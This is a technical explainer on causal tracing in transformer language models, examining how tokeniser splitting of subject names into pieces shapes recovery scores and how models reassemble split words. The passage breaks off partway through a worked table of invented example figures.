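# How split words affect causal-tracing results in transformer language models

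## What does causal tracing measure, and where does the tokeniser come in?

Causal tracing is a technique for finding which internal states of a language model an answer depends on. A researcher takes a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", damages the words that name the subject, and then restores undamaged internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the answer "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to investigate where a model stores facts. Its best-known finding is that restoring a single middle-layer state at the last position of the subject's name recovers much of the answer's lost probability.

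Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which covers any experiment that replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) treats the two names as synonyms. A practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advises against the name "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for the original version, while others use it for any patch from an undamaged run into a damaged one. The narrow sense is more useful because it refers to a specific procedure, in which the experimenter damages a run with random noise and then restores clean states one place at a time.

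Causal tracing tests positions in a sequence, and a separate program, the tokeniser, determines those positions. The tokeniser often splits words, so the last position of a name may hold only a fragment of a word. If a strong effect appears there, it is unclear how much of it comes from the name and how much from the split.

### How a name becomes a row of positions

A tokeniser cuts text into units from a fixed list, the vocabulary, before the model processes it. Each unit is called a token, or piece, and often covers only part of a word. GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 all use versions of byte-pair encoding. This method starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, which in English text are roughly single characters. A program then finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats the process tens of thousands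 of times. Common words become single entries this way. The parts of a rare word don't occur together often enough to be merged into one entry, so the tokeniser builds the word from shorter entries that it shares with other words. Surnames, place names and technical terms are split the most, especially names from languages that were scarce in the counted text.

How a word is split also depends on how many merges the tokeniser's designers allowed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, while those of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are well over twice as large. The same name can be one token in one model and three in another. The split can also vary within a model, because tokenisers of this type usually attach the preceding space to a word's first token, and a word at the start of a text has no preceding space.

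The Space Needle prompt shows the result. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, print a trace of it in a paper whose main model is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. "Space" stays whole. "Needle" does not:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece | The | Space | Need | le | is | in | the | city | of |
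| Part of the subject | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The last subject token, meaning the final piece of the name that the prompt is about, is "le". It has no meaning of its own, and the model starts with the same vector there as it does for "le" in any other word containing this piece. The piece "Need" is hardly more informative, since it is an English word with an unrelated meaning.

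A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does not glue the pieces together before it starts work. It looks up a vector for each piece, the embedding, and carries a separate vector for each position through every layer. Write h(i, l) for the state at position i after layer l. Each layer adds two contributions to the state below it:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a is the output of attention, which draws on the states at position i and earlier positions. The term m is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each piece has its own column of states, one per layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the nine pieces of the Space Needle prompt give 9 × 28 = 252 states. If "Needle" were one piece, the same sentence would have eight columns and 224 states.

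Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the state at "Need" can depend on "The Space Need" but not on how the word continues. The state at "le" is the first that can depend on the complete name. Models combine the pieces of a split word into one representation, usually at the last piece, in a process called detokenisation.

### Three runs and a grid

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same model on the same prompt.

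In the clean run, the model processes the unaltered prompt. The researcher saves every internal state and records the probability of the correct answer. For the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle".

In the corrupted run the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all pieces of the subject and lets the model continue normally. The original paper illustrates this with the same landmark, and Meng and colleagues mark all four pieces as corrupted there, the article "The" included. They set the standard deviation of the noise at three times that of the embeddings themselves. In the example from Hase and colleagues the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. (Noise is one way to do the damage; another, symmetric token replacement, swaps the name for a similar one with the same number of tokens.)

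The patched run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one position and layer, say "le" at layer 15, the researcher replaces the damaged state with the one saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation then runs without further intervention. The states at "The", "Space" and "Need" stay damaged, so any recovery of the answer must come through the restored state.

Let P stand for the probability of the correct answer. The total effect is the drop that the noise causes:

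TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect of a state is the rise that its restoration causes:

IE(i, l) = P(patched at position i, layer l) − P(corrupted)

Recovery is the one divided by the other:

Recovery(i, l) = IE(i, l) / TE

A recovery of 0 means that the patch restored none of the lost probability, and 1 means that it restored all of it. In the Space Needle example, the total effect is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. If patching in one clean state at "le" raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.600 (an invented value), the indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599 and the recovery would be 0.599 / 0.922 ≈ 0.65. Recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, it is negative when a patch lowers the answer's probability further, and Meng and colleagues found negative average effects at positions before the last subject token in the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX.

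Recovery has several names in the literature. Hase and colleagues call it the "fractional" tracing effect. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, multiply it by 100 and call it the normalized average indirect effect. They chose it because the size of the drop varies widely between models. They compute recovery for each fact and then take the average, which is different from dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect. Suppose one fact has a total effect of 0.90 and an indirect effect of 0.45, and another has 0.10 and 0.09. The recoveries are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.70. Dividing the averages instead gives 0.54, because the fact with the larger drop has more weight. Results in the two forms are not directly comparable. Meng and colleagues reported average indirect effects without dividing.

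To fill the grid, the researcher repeats the patched run for every combination of position and layer and colours each cell by its effect. The Space Needle prompt in GPT-J takes 252 runs. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten different draws for each text. The model's architecture fixes the results in some cells, so only the others can be informative. The model computes its output from the last position in the last layer, so a clean state there restores the answer completely. Positions before the subject always score 0 because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the noise never reaches them.

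Researchers can use the same grid to show attention and the MLPs separately by restoring only a(i, l) or only m(i, l). Meng and colleagues found that restoring one of these small contributions alone generally had a negligible effect, so they restored a window of ten neighbouring layers at once and plotted the result near its middle. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that such windows gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one by one. A windowed score describes the joint effect of a group of layers and cannot be divided among them.

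Putting a clean state into a damaged run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains. A bright cell therefore doesn't show that the model needs the state, or where the information in it came from. A clean state at layer 15 already contains the results of all the undamaged computation below it, including whatever attention brought in from earlier positions, so the decisive step may have happened several layers down or in a neighbouring column. Dark cells are ambiguous too, because if the model can only produce the answer from two intact states together, restoring either one alone has no effect and both look irrelevant.

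### The result in GPT-2 XL

The finding that made causal tracing well known comes from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Meng and colleagues had the model continue prompts from CounterFact, their own collection of factual statements. They then randomly sampled 1,000 of the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word in the model's output. The model's predictions of these facts were still fairly weak, with the correct answer averaging 27.0% probability in the clean run. Adding noise at three standard deviations to the subject lowered that average to 8.47%. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

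Two regions of the grid stood out. One lies at the last position of the prompt in the upper layers, just before the model produces its answer, and surprised nobody. The other lies in the middle layers at the last subject token, and the authors presented it as a new discovery. Their averages for that position are as follows, with the last column added by simple division:

| Restored at the last subject token | Average indirect effect | Share of the average total effect |
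|---|---|---|
| One state, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 0.47 |
| MLP outputs, window of ten layers | 6.6 points | 0.35 |
| Attention outputs, window of ten layers | 1.6 points | 0.09 |

On average, restoring one of the several hundred vectors in the grid recovered almost half of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name. Later work has disputed this interpretation.

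The paper's figures for restoring the single state at layer 15 are inconsistent. The appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoration, which is 6.5 points above the corrupted run, but the reported indirect effect of 8.7 points would require about 17.2%. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the ten-layer window of MLP outputs centred on layer 17, where it matches the reported 6.6 points up to rounding. The MLP figure was probably copied into the wrong sentence, but nothing in the paper confirms this. With 15.0%, the share for the single state would be about 0.35 instead of 0.47, so anyone who quotes the result should say which figure they used.

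The averages also hide differences between facts, since the most effective layer evidently varies from one fact to the next. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the mean probability after restoration rose to 19.5%, 11 points above the corrupted run.

Later experiments on other models found the early site at the same position but differed on which component contributes most. Park and Jo traced facts in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, they found the early site at the last subject token, with MLPs contributing most. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in their Qwen models attention in the earliest layers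 had the larger effect. Park and Jo also saw early attention contribute in Qwen, but less than MLPs. Park and Jo's Qwen model was several times larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter one that Choe and colleagues discuss in most detail, and the two teams used different samples of facts, so their results may not actually conflict. Because the last subject token matters across several models, its role is harder to attribute to a quirk of GPT-2 XL. It remains unclear whether the position matters because a name ends there or, in some of the prompts, because a split word ends there.

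### Split words and names of several words

Prompts differ in length, so an average over 1,000 of them has to group positions by role, such as "last subject token". This role includes both whole words and fragments of words. Meng and colleagues use "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" as a sample fact in their slides. If the tokeniser keeps both words of the name whole, the last subject token is "Davis", a complete surname. In the Space Needle prompt, it is "le", which has its own position only because the tokeniser split a word. A tokeniser that never split words would still put "Miles" and "Davis" in two columns, so splitting could not explain a peak at "Davis". The backward-looking attention described above may be enough to explain it, since "Davis" is the first position at which the whole name is available.

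"The Space Needle" belongs to both categories because it has three words and the tokeniser split one of them in two. If "Needle" were kept whole, the trace would have one fewer column, but the subject would still have three tokens, including a last one. A peak at "le" in this one prompt is therefore weak evidence about splitting. It might come from the end of a split word or from the end of a name of several words, and the trace would look the same in both cases.

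In names of several words, the position of the effect can also depend on what the words mean. Meng and colleagues show traces in which the last subject token is not decisive. When GPT-2 XL completes a sentence about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the effect is at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" adds little. For the maker of Windows Media Player the decisive position is "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is mainly "Madame". The meanings of the words explain at least the first two results, because "Electric", for example, could belong to any number of companies. Boundaries inside a word can't be interpreted this way, because they follow from counts of letter sequences. The same collection includes a trace for the file system NTFS, a spelled-out acronym, where the decisive effect is at the last letter. An "S" on its own identifies nothing, so the effect of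 the state at that position must come from what the model has gathered from the earlier letters.

A tokenisation artefact is a feature of a tracing result that would change if the same text were split differently while its meaning stayed the same. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the trace with another that the researcher may never have run. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) applies similar reasoning to predictions instead of traces. It defines the causal effect of a piece as the difference that its presence in the vocabulary makes to a model's ability to predict the corresponding string of characters. Other papers use the term "artefact" more loosely. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) counts strange outputs on under-trained tokens and poor arithmetic among "tokenization artifacts", though these are behavioural failures that can be observed without a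 tracing experiment.

By the narrower definition, some artefacts are trivial. A different split changes the number of columns and the label on the last one, which would read "Needle" instead of "le" if that word were a single token. It matters more whether the peak would keep its height and stay at the same layers, and whether the earlier positions of the name would still look unimportant. An artefact in this sense is not a measurement error. If restoring the state at "le" brings "Seattle" back, then that state is sufficient in that prompt, however the tokeniser created the position. The mistake would be to credit the landmark with an effect that depends on the split. Comparing "Miles Davis" with a singer who has a one-word name cannot reveal this mistake, because the two prompts differ in meaning as well as in length. The comparison has to keep the word and change the split. *Inside the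 LLM Word Factory* does this with words that the tokeniser would normally leave whole. Each word goes through the model once as a single token and once in an artificial split, and the paper compares the state at the single token with the state at the last piece.

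## How does a model put a split word back together?

A model reassembles a split word at the word's last piece, in two steps. Attention first brings in information from the earlier pieces. The MLP at that position then combines this information with the last piece's embedding, and the resulting state comes to resemble the one the model would have computed if the word were a single token. In the Space Needle prompt, attention would carry information from "Need" to "le", and the MLP there would combine the two into a representation of "Needle". The evidence for this comes from experiments on other words. Their results agree on where the pieces are combined and roughly when, but less on what the MLP does, and in several experiments the model never combined the pieces of a sizeable share of words.

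### Measuring success

The most detailed of these experiments are in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, by Benzi Busigin and Yuval Pinter. Their main model is Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. For their comparison of whole and artificially split words, they gathered 8,933 one-token English words and cut "table", for example, into "ta" and "ble". If reassembly works, the state at "ble" should end up close to the state at "table". They call the degree of closeness canonicity and measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

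canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

Here h_split is the state at the last piece and h_whole is the state at the single token, both after layer 30. Layer numbering starts at zero, so layer 30 is the second-to-last layer, and layer 1, where most of the reassembly happens, is the second. Busigin and Pinter avoided the final layer because it reshapes the state for predicting the next token.

Canonicity is a geometric measure, but it correlates with how often the model predicts the same next token for the split and unsplit word. The most likely next token was the same 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

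The word "advanced" shows both outcomes. When it is split as "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts almost the same continuations as it does for the whole word, such as "technology". When it is split as "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The first split works even though only the second follows English grammar. Several other words fail in the same way. After "show" and "n", the model's top continuation is "ights", which would make "nights", and after "media" and "n", it is "ation", which would make "nation".

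The paper acknowledges that the measure has a built-in bias. It compares the model's internal state for the split word with its state for the whole word, so a split would count as a partial failure even if the model handled it perfectly well through a different internal representation.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Whether a model can reassemble a split word depends on both pieces, which are processed by attention and then by the MLP. To separate the contributions of these two components, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of two-piece words that share one piece and differ in the other. In each pair, the model reassembles one word well and the other badly, and their canonicity differs by at least 0.30. They then copied a single component's output at the last piece from the run on the well-reassembled word into the run on the other word, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

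The split "po" + "or" succeeds with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" fails with 0.48. Both end in "or", so the embedding of the last piece can't explain the difference. Anything that distinguishes the two runs at "or" must have come from the first piece through attention. In "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51), the first piece is the same, so attention can carry nearly the same information from it. The difference must then come from what the model does with the last piece.

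They scored each patch by how far it moved the failed run towards the successful run's word. For example, patching "error" with a state from "poor" counts as a success if the result looks like "poor". The score has the same form as recovery, with similarity in place of probability. For pairs with a shared last piece, the average similarity to the successful run's word was 0.44 in the failed run, 0.91 in the successful run and 0.69 after patching attention in layer 1. The patch closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap.

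| Piece that differs | Pairs | Gap closed by layer-1 attention | Most that any one MLP closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ("poor", "error") | 6,409 | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| Last ("folder", "food") | 6,254 | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

The 1% is as informative as the two larger effects. Two words that share a first piece can still have different attention outputs, because the last piece affects how attention is distributed. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared the outputs directly and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 within these pairs, against 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Attention's contribution at layer 1 thus depends mainly on the first piece and contains little information about whether the model will put the word back together. The MLP determines that when it combines this contribution with the last piece.

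A small part of each patch's effect is generic, since patching in the same component's output from an unrelated word still closed 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the MLP. The patches also changed the model's predictions. With attention patched, the model's top next token matched the one for the successful run's unsplit word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. An uninterrupted successful split matched in 60.4% of cases, so patching attention alone closed less than half of the difference.

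Early attention also moves information between ordinary words, which could explain the effect. As a control, Busigin and Pinter patched layer-1 attention in 1,000 sequences of two whole words, in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token reference, so they scored both conditions by similarity to the late state of the successful or source run. By this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for two-word sequences.

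The control is convincing for phrases like "the cat", in which "cat" means much the same whatever precedes it. It is less convincing for names like "Miles Davis" or "Space Needle", in which the last word identifies the person or place only in combination with the first. Such names might behave like "the cat", like a split word, or somewhere in between, and the paper reports no separate test of them.

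### How attention selects the right pieces

Each layer has several attention heads, which independently select positions and copy information from them. Llama 2 7B has 32 per layer, and three of them account for most of layer 1's contribution to reassembling the word. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three at once closed 39%, more than the 24% obtained by adding the separate results. Busigin and Pinter found that what these heads write at the last piece is only slightly aligned with the embedding of the whole word, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053. They describe it as a nudge, and the word itself is not yet represented at this point.

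Why would a head attend from one piece to exactly the piece that completes it? Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the answer in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. In this model, the input to the first attention layer at position i is the sum of an embedding for the piece, e(i), and a vector for the position, p(i), divided by a scaling factor σ(i):

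x(i) = (e(i) + p(i)) / σ(i)

A head's score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is

s(i, j) = x(i) W x(j)ᵀ + b x(j)ᵀ

where the matrix W and the vector b are fixed after training. Substituting the first formula into the second and multiplying out gives six terms. One of them, e(i) W e(j)ᵀ / (σ(i) σ(j)), depends on the two pieces and, apart from the scaling, not on where they stand. It can be calculated for any pair in the vocabulary.

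Kamoda and colleagues fixed the later piece of a word and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary entries as possible earlier pieces. For "iens", the top entry in two of the twelve heads was "sap", which makes "sapiens". In one of these heads, the second was "Al", which makes "Aliens". They then tested whether high scores went to pairs that often occur next to each other in a large collection of web text, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81, while head 1, which favours a repeat of the same token, scored 0.40. The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens. A piece therefore attends most strongly to a neighbour that often precedes it, which is usually where the rest of the word is.

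The same head gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" as predecessors of "Jackson", and all of these are whole words. First-layer attention in GPT-2 thus seems to respond to frequent combinations, whether or not a word boundary lies between the parts, so famous names may not behave like "the cat" in the two-word control.

Kamoda and colleagues analyse one layer of one small model. Their neat separation of pieces from positions depends on GPT-2's way of encoding position, which most newer models no longer use. A bias towards close neighbours also affects whole words, which need no reassembly, and the analysis leaves open how the model switches the bias off in those cases.

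### Composition or lookup?

The MLPs' role is less settled. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) describe it as retrieval, in which attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then fetch the whole word from an "inner lexicon" stored in their weights. They tested this in Llama 2 7B with words such as "eating", which they split into "eat" and "ing". At the last piece of each word, they deleted any MLP output that resembled the embedding of the whole word, which affected only about 5% of the layers. The share of words that could be identified from the state at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, whereas deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random made hardly any difference.

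That result is partly built into the method, because the deleted outputs were the ones that already looked like the word. A second test measured something further downstream. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for capital cities, with each country's name artificially split in two:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name as a single token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs deleted | 74% |
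| Split, outputs resembling the name deleted | 41% |

The model needs these MLP outputs to use a split name in a factual answer. General damage doesn't explain the drop, since random deletions caused a much smaller one. The first two rows also give a rough estimate of the effect of splitting alone, a loss of seven percentage points with nothing deleted.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* confirms that the MLP matters but disputes that it performs a lookup. Deleting the layer-1 MLP's output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. When Busigin and Pinter instead scaled the output gradually from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly, with no threshold. They conclude that the MLP composes the word continuously and does not perform a discrete lookup. Their test can't rule out a lookup, though, because it scales the output after the MLP has computed it. If the MLP had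 looked up a stored vector, adding half of that vector could also produce about half of the effect. Varying the MLP's input would be a more direct test. Both papers agree that early MLPs at the last piece do work that the model wouldn't need if the word were a single token, and for causal tracing this matters more than whether that work is a lookup.

### How many layers it takes

To measure how many layers Llama 2 7B takes to put a split word back together, Busigin and Pinter replaced the entire state at the word's last piece, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. That was layer 2 for words in two pieces and layer 6 for words in six. Going from two pieces to three adds about three layers, but each piece after that adds less than one.

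Longer words take fewer layers to reassemble than one might expect because the middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter damaged the states at the middle positions in a successful run, canonicity at the last piece fell, even though the middle tokens were identical in both runs. Damaging all the middle positions together lowered it by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each position has its own window of two or three layers, which is about one layer deeper with each step to the right. The model also needs more layers when the differing piece is farther from the end of the word. In three-piece words, it reaches the 80% mark at layer 3 when only the middle piece differs and at layer 5 when the first piece differs.

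Other models can take much longer. Busigin and Pinter repeated the measurement in twelve models from eight families, and the results divide according to how the models encode position. Rotary encoding builds the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation. ALiBi also works with relative distance, by lowering attention scores as tokens get further apart. Learned absolute encoding, the kind in GPT-2, adds a trained vector for each slot in the sequence, so the model has to work out distances for itself. The table gives the first layer at which patching closed 80% of the gap:

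| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary position embeddings and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute ones. In the detailed results, the 5 to 10 range holds only for words split into two pieces, and the range for rotary models on those words is 1 to 3 layers.

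Of the properties compared, only position encoding separates the groups cleanly. For instance, GPT-J and OPT-6.7B use the same tokeniser and are similar in size, but two-piece words need one layer in GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, and ten in OPT, which has learned positions. However, the twelve models were already trained and differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't establish that position encoding causes the difference. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding piece in a single step, but they say they haven't tested this.

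GPT-2 XL is among the slow models, reaching the 80% mark at layer 7 for words split into two pieces, layer 14 for three and layer 17 for four. In the same model, Meng and colleagues found the largest average effect of a single state at layer 15. If names behave like the artificially split words, the model may still be assembling a four-piece name at layer 15, where causal tracing has its best-known peak.

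These depths appear to conflict with the first-layer structure that Kamoda and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, replacing the whole state at the last piece after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Both findings could hold if the first layer begins the process by attending to the correct neighbour and most of the assembly happens later, but nobody has run both analyses on the same model.

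### What the last position contains afterwards

By layer 2, the state at the last piece of a two-piece word in Llama 2 7B contains nearly everything that later layers need, though it doesn't resemble the word yet. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words at random into two to five pieces, kept the 100 tokens of original context before each word, and compared the state at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. In the early layers, the closest match was the original word in only a few cases. The rate was high from layer 8 and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15, then declined, possibly because the state was starting to represent the next token. The original word was the closest match in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words.

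The two measurements give different layers, 2 and 15, because they test different things. Patching shows when the state contains enough information for the rest of the model to finish assembling the word, while the comparison with embeddings shows when the assembled word can be detected in the state itself. Restoring the state at layer 3 may therefore restore a word that no simple readout would find there.

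As a model combines the pieces of a split word, the individual pieces become harder to identify from its internal states. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe predicted the token at a fixed distance from the state's position, up to three places back. They applied the probes to 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly and to 80,606 words from Wikipedia that its tokeniser splits. At most positions, the probes could identify the current and preceding tokens well into the network, but at the last piece of a split word or a longer name, their accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers.

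The loss was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. It was absent for single-token subjects, where the probes still identified the preceding token nearly 100% of the time. Feucht and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention across 5,571 two-piece words. In the first two or three layers, the second piece attended strongly to the first, more than a whole word attends to the token before it. In later layers, this attention fell by up to about 90%, to below the level for whole words.

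"Erasure" may be too strong a word for what the probes show, because a linear probe can miss information that the model has stored in another form. The effect is also an unreliable sign that the model has put a split word back together. Feucht and colleagues based a score on it and used the score to pick out units of meaning in 500 Wikipedia articles. Split words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences found for Llama 2, but only 5% for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large. Many of the other Llama 3 sequences were fragments of stock phrases.

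### Words that have no single token

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* needs a single-token version of every word as its reference, so it excludes the words that tokenisers actually split, including most proper names. Busigin and Pinter also converted their word lists to lower case, which removed capitalised names. They write that it is an open question whether their two-step mechanism applies to naturally split words. Most causal-tracing prompts are about proper names, so the study's percentages and depths may not apply to "Needle".

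Indirect evidence suggests that models also combine the pieces of naturally split words at the last piece, though less reliably. Kaplan and colleagues took the state at the last piece of such a word, inserted it into a new prompt in place of a single token, and instructed Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word, piece by piece, in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the word. These words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, or the method may have failed to retrieve them.

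The model could also have been responding to familiar letter sequences rather than complete words. To address this, Kaplan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 10,000 real words from nonsense words made of the same pieces. The classifier was right up to 89% of the time using the model's state at the last piece, but only 61% of the time using the state at the second-to-last piece, even though the pieces up to that point are just as typical of real words.

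Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) provide the closest evidence for names in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They used news text in which 87% of the names have two or more pieces, extracted the state at each name's last piece, and trained an extra input vector that prompts the model to write out the name from that state alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The same procedure worked only 9% of the time for arbitrary sequences of three tokens that end at a word boundary, so the ability is specific to names and perhaps other meaningful units.

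When Morand and colleagues also gave one of these models, Phi-2, the original sentence, its success rate rose from 64% to 93%. They infer that the last position doesn't generally hold the whole name, and that the model goes back to the earlier pieces when it needs the exact wording. Some of the shortfall comes from strict scoring, which counts "New York City" as an error if the text had "NYC". Many of the failures were close in meaning, so a state can represent the right entity without preserving its spelling.

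A name's frequency in the training text mattered more than its number of pieces, though the two are hard to separate because rare names usually have more pieces. A model may recognise some famous names before they are complete. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", before it reaches "el" and "Tower".

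## How can splitting a word change the recovery score?

Splitting a subject's name can raise or lower its recovery score even when the information the model stores about the subject stays the same. One reason is that the model has to combine the pieces before it can use the name. The other reasons are how researchers calculate the score and how they combine scores from several positions. All numbers in the worked examples are invented and marked as such.

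### The layer at which a restored state is enough

If the subject is a single token, the corrupted run differs from the clean run only by the noise on one embedding. Restoring that embedding, which is the state at layer 0, removes all of the noise. The patched run is then identical to the clean run, so

Recovery(i, 0) = (P(clean) − P(corrupted)) / TE = 1

The score is 1 by construction, regardless of what information the model has stored or where. The score tends to fall in higher layers because later positions have already received information from the damaged state in lower layers. In the top layer, it is 0 if the prompt continues after the subject, because no later computation uses the state at that position.

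If the subject is split into three pieces, restoring the last piece at layer 0 returns only a fragment, such as "le", and the other two pieces stay noisy. A clean state from a higher layer can represent the complete name, because attention has already brought in the earlier pieces. The following invented example has a clean probability of 0.90 and a corrupted probability of 0.10, which gives a total effect of 0.80:

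| Layer of the restored state | One token: probability after patching | One token: recovery | Last of three pieces: probability after patching | Last of three pieces: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 8 (pieces combined) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Top layer | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The one-token curve starts at its maximum and falls. The curve for the split name rises from 0.06 to a peak of 0.88 in the middle layers, then falls. This rise could occur because the model puts the name together at its last piece, even if it retrieves the fact much later, at the last position of the prompt. Restoring a clean state that represents the name brings the answer back just as well as restoring one that already contains the fact, so the rise alone doesn't show when the model retrieves the fact. Names of several whole words can produce the same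 pattern, since restoring the embedding of "Davis" doesn't restore "Miles".

Averaging over names can hide sharp jumps in recovery. For example, the recovery scores of three names in GPT-2 XL, split into two, three and four pieces, could jump from 0.06 to 0.88 at layers 7, 14 and 17 respectively. These scores are invented, but the layers are those Busigin and Pinter measured for artificially split words. The average score would be 0.06 at layer 5, 0.33 at layer 10, 0.61 at layer 15 and 0.88 at layer 18. It would seem to rise gradually across a dozen layers, although each name's score jumps only once.

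Compared with a one-token name, a split name has a lower score at the last subject token in the early layers, and its score peaks at a later layer. Once the model has combined the pieces, the two scores can be close. A split also creates new positions that may have some influence. For example, restoring the first piece at layer 0 lets the later pieces attend to an undamaged representation, which may recover part of the answer. The scores at these new positions will usually be low, so whether they count as influential depends on the threshold.

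The guaranteed score of 1 applies only when a researcher restores whole states. Restoring MLP outputs alone leaves the noise on the embedding, so even a one-token subject's score has no fixed starting value. Splitting still affects the score, because the early MLP outputs at the last piece help assemble the word from its pieces.

In GPT-J, restoring attention outputs in the first layers at the last subject token has a strong effect, which may come from assembling the name from its tokens. The effect is much weaker in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues saw the same difference in GPT-NeoX and offered two explanations. Attention might store more of the facts in these models, or the models might have to process the name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers. The second explanation fits GPT-J better than GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers, almost as many as GPT-2 XL. *Mass-Editing Memory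 in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by Meng and colleagues, attributes the effect in GPT-J to the model "recognizing and chunking" the subject's name. Busigin and Pinter's results are consistent with this, since GPT-J reassembled split words in far fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. But some names in the prompts consist of several whole words, so the effect can't be attributed to split words alone.

The follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, also tested whether attention at this position matters for recalling the fact. It froze the attention outputs at the last subject token in their corrupted form, repeated the trace of whole states and found that the curve didn't shift. It concludes that attention there is not an important mediator of recall. That may be right, but the test is weak evidence about whether attention combines the pieces of a split word. In the patched run the earlier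 pieces are still noisy, so attention mostly brings in noise from them whether it is frozen or not. The curve would barely move even if attention had gathered all of the pieces in the clean run.

### The size of the drop

Recovery is a fraction, so it also depends on how far the noise lowered the answer's probability. Three invented names illustrate this:

| Name | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Total effect | Indirect effect | Recovery |
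|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
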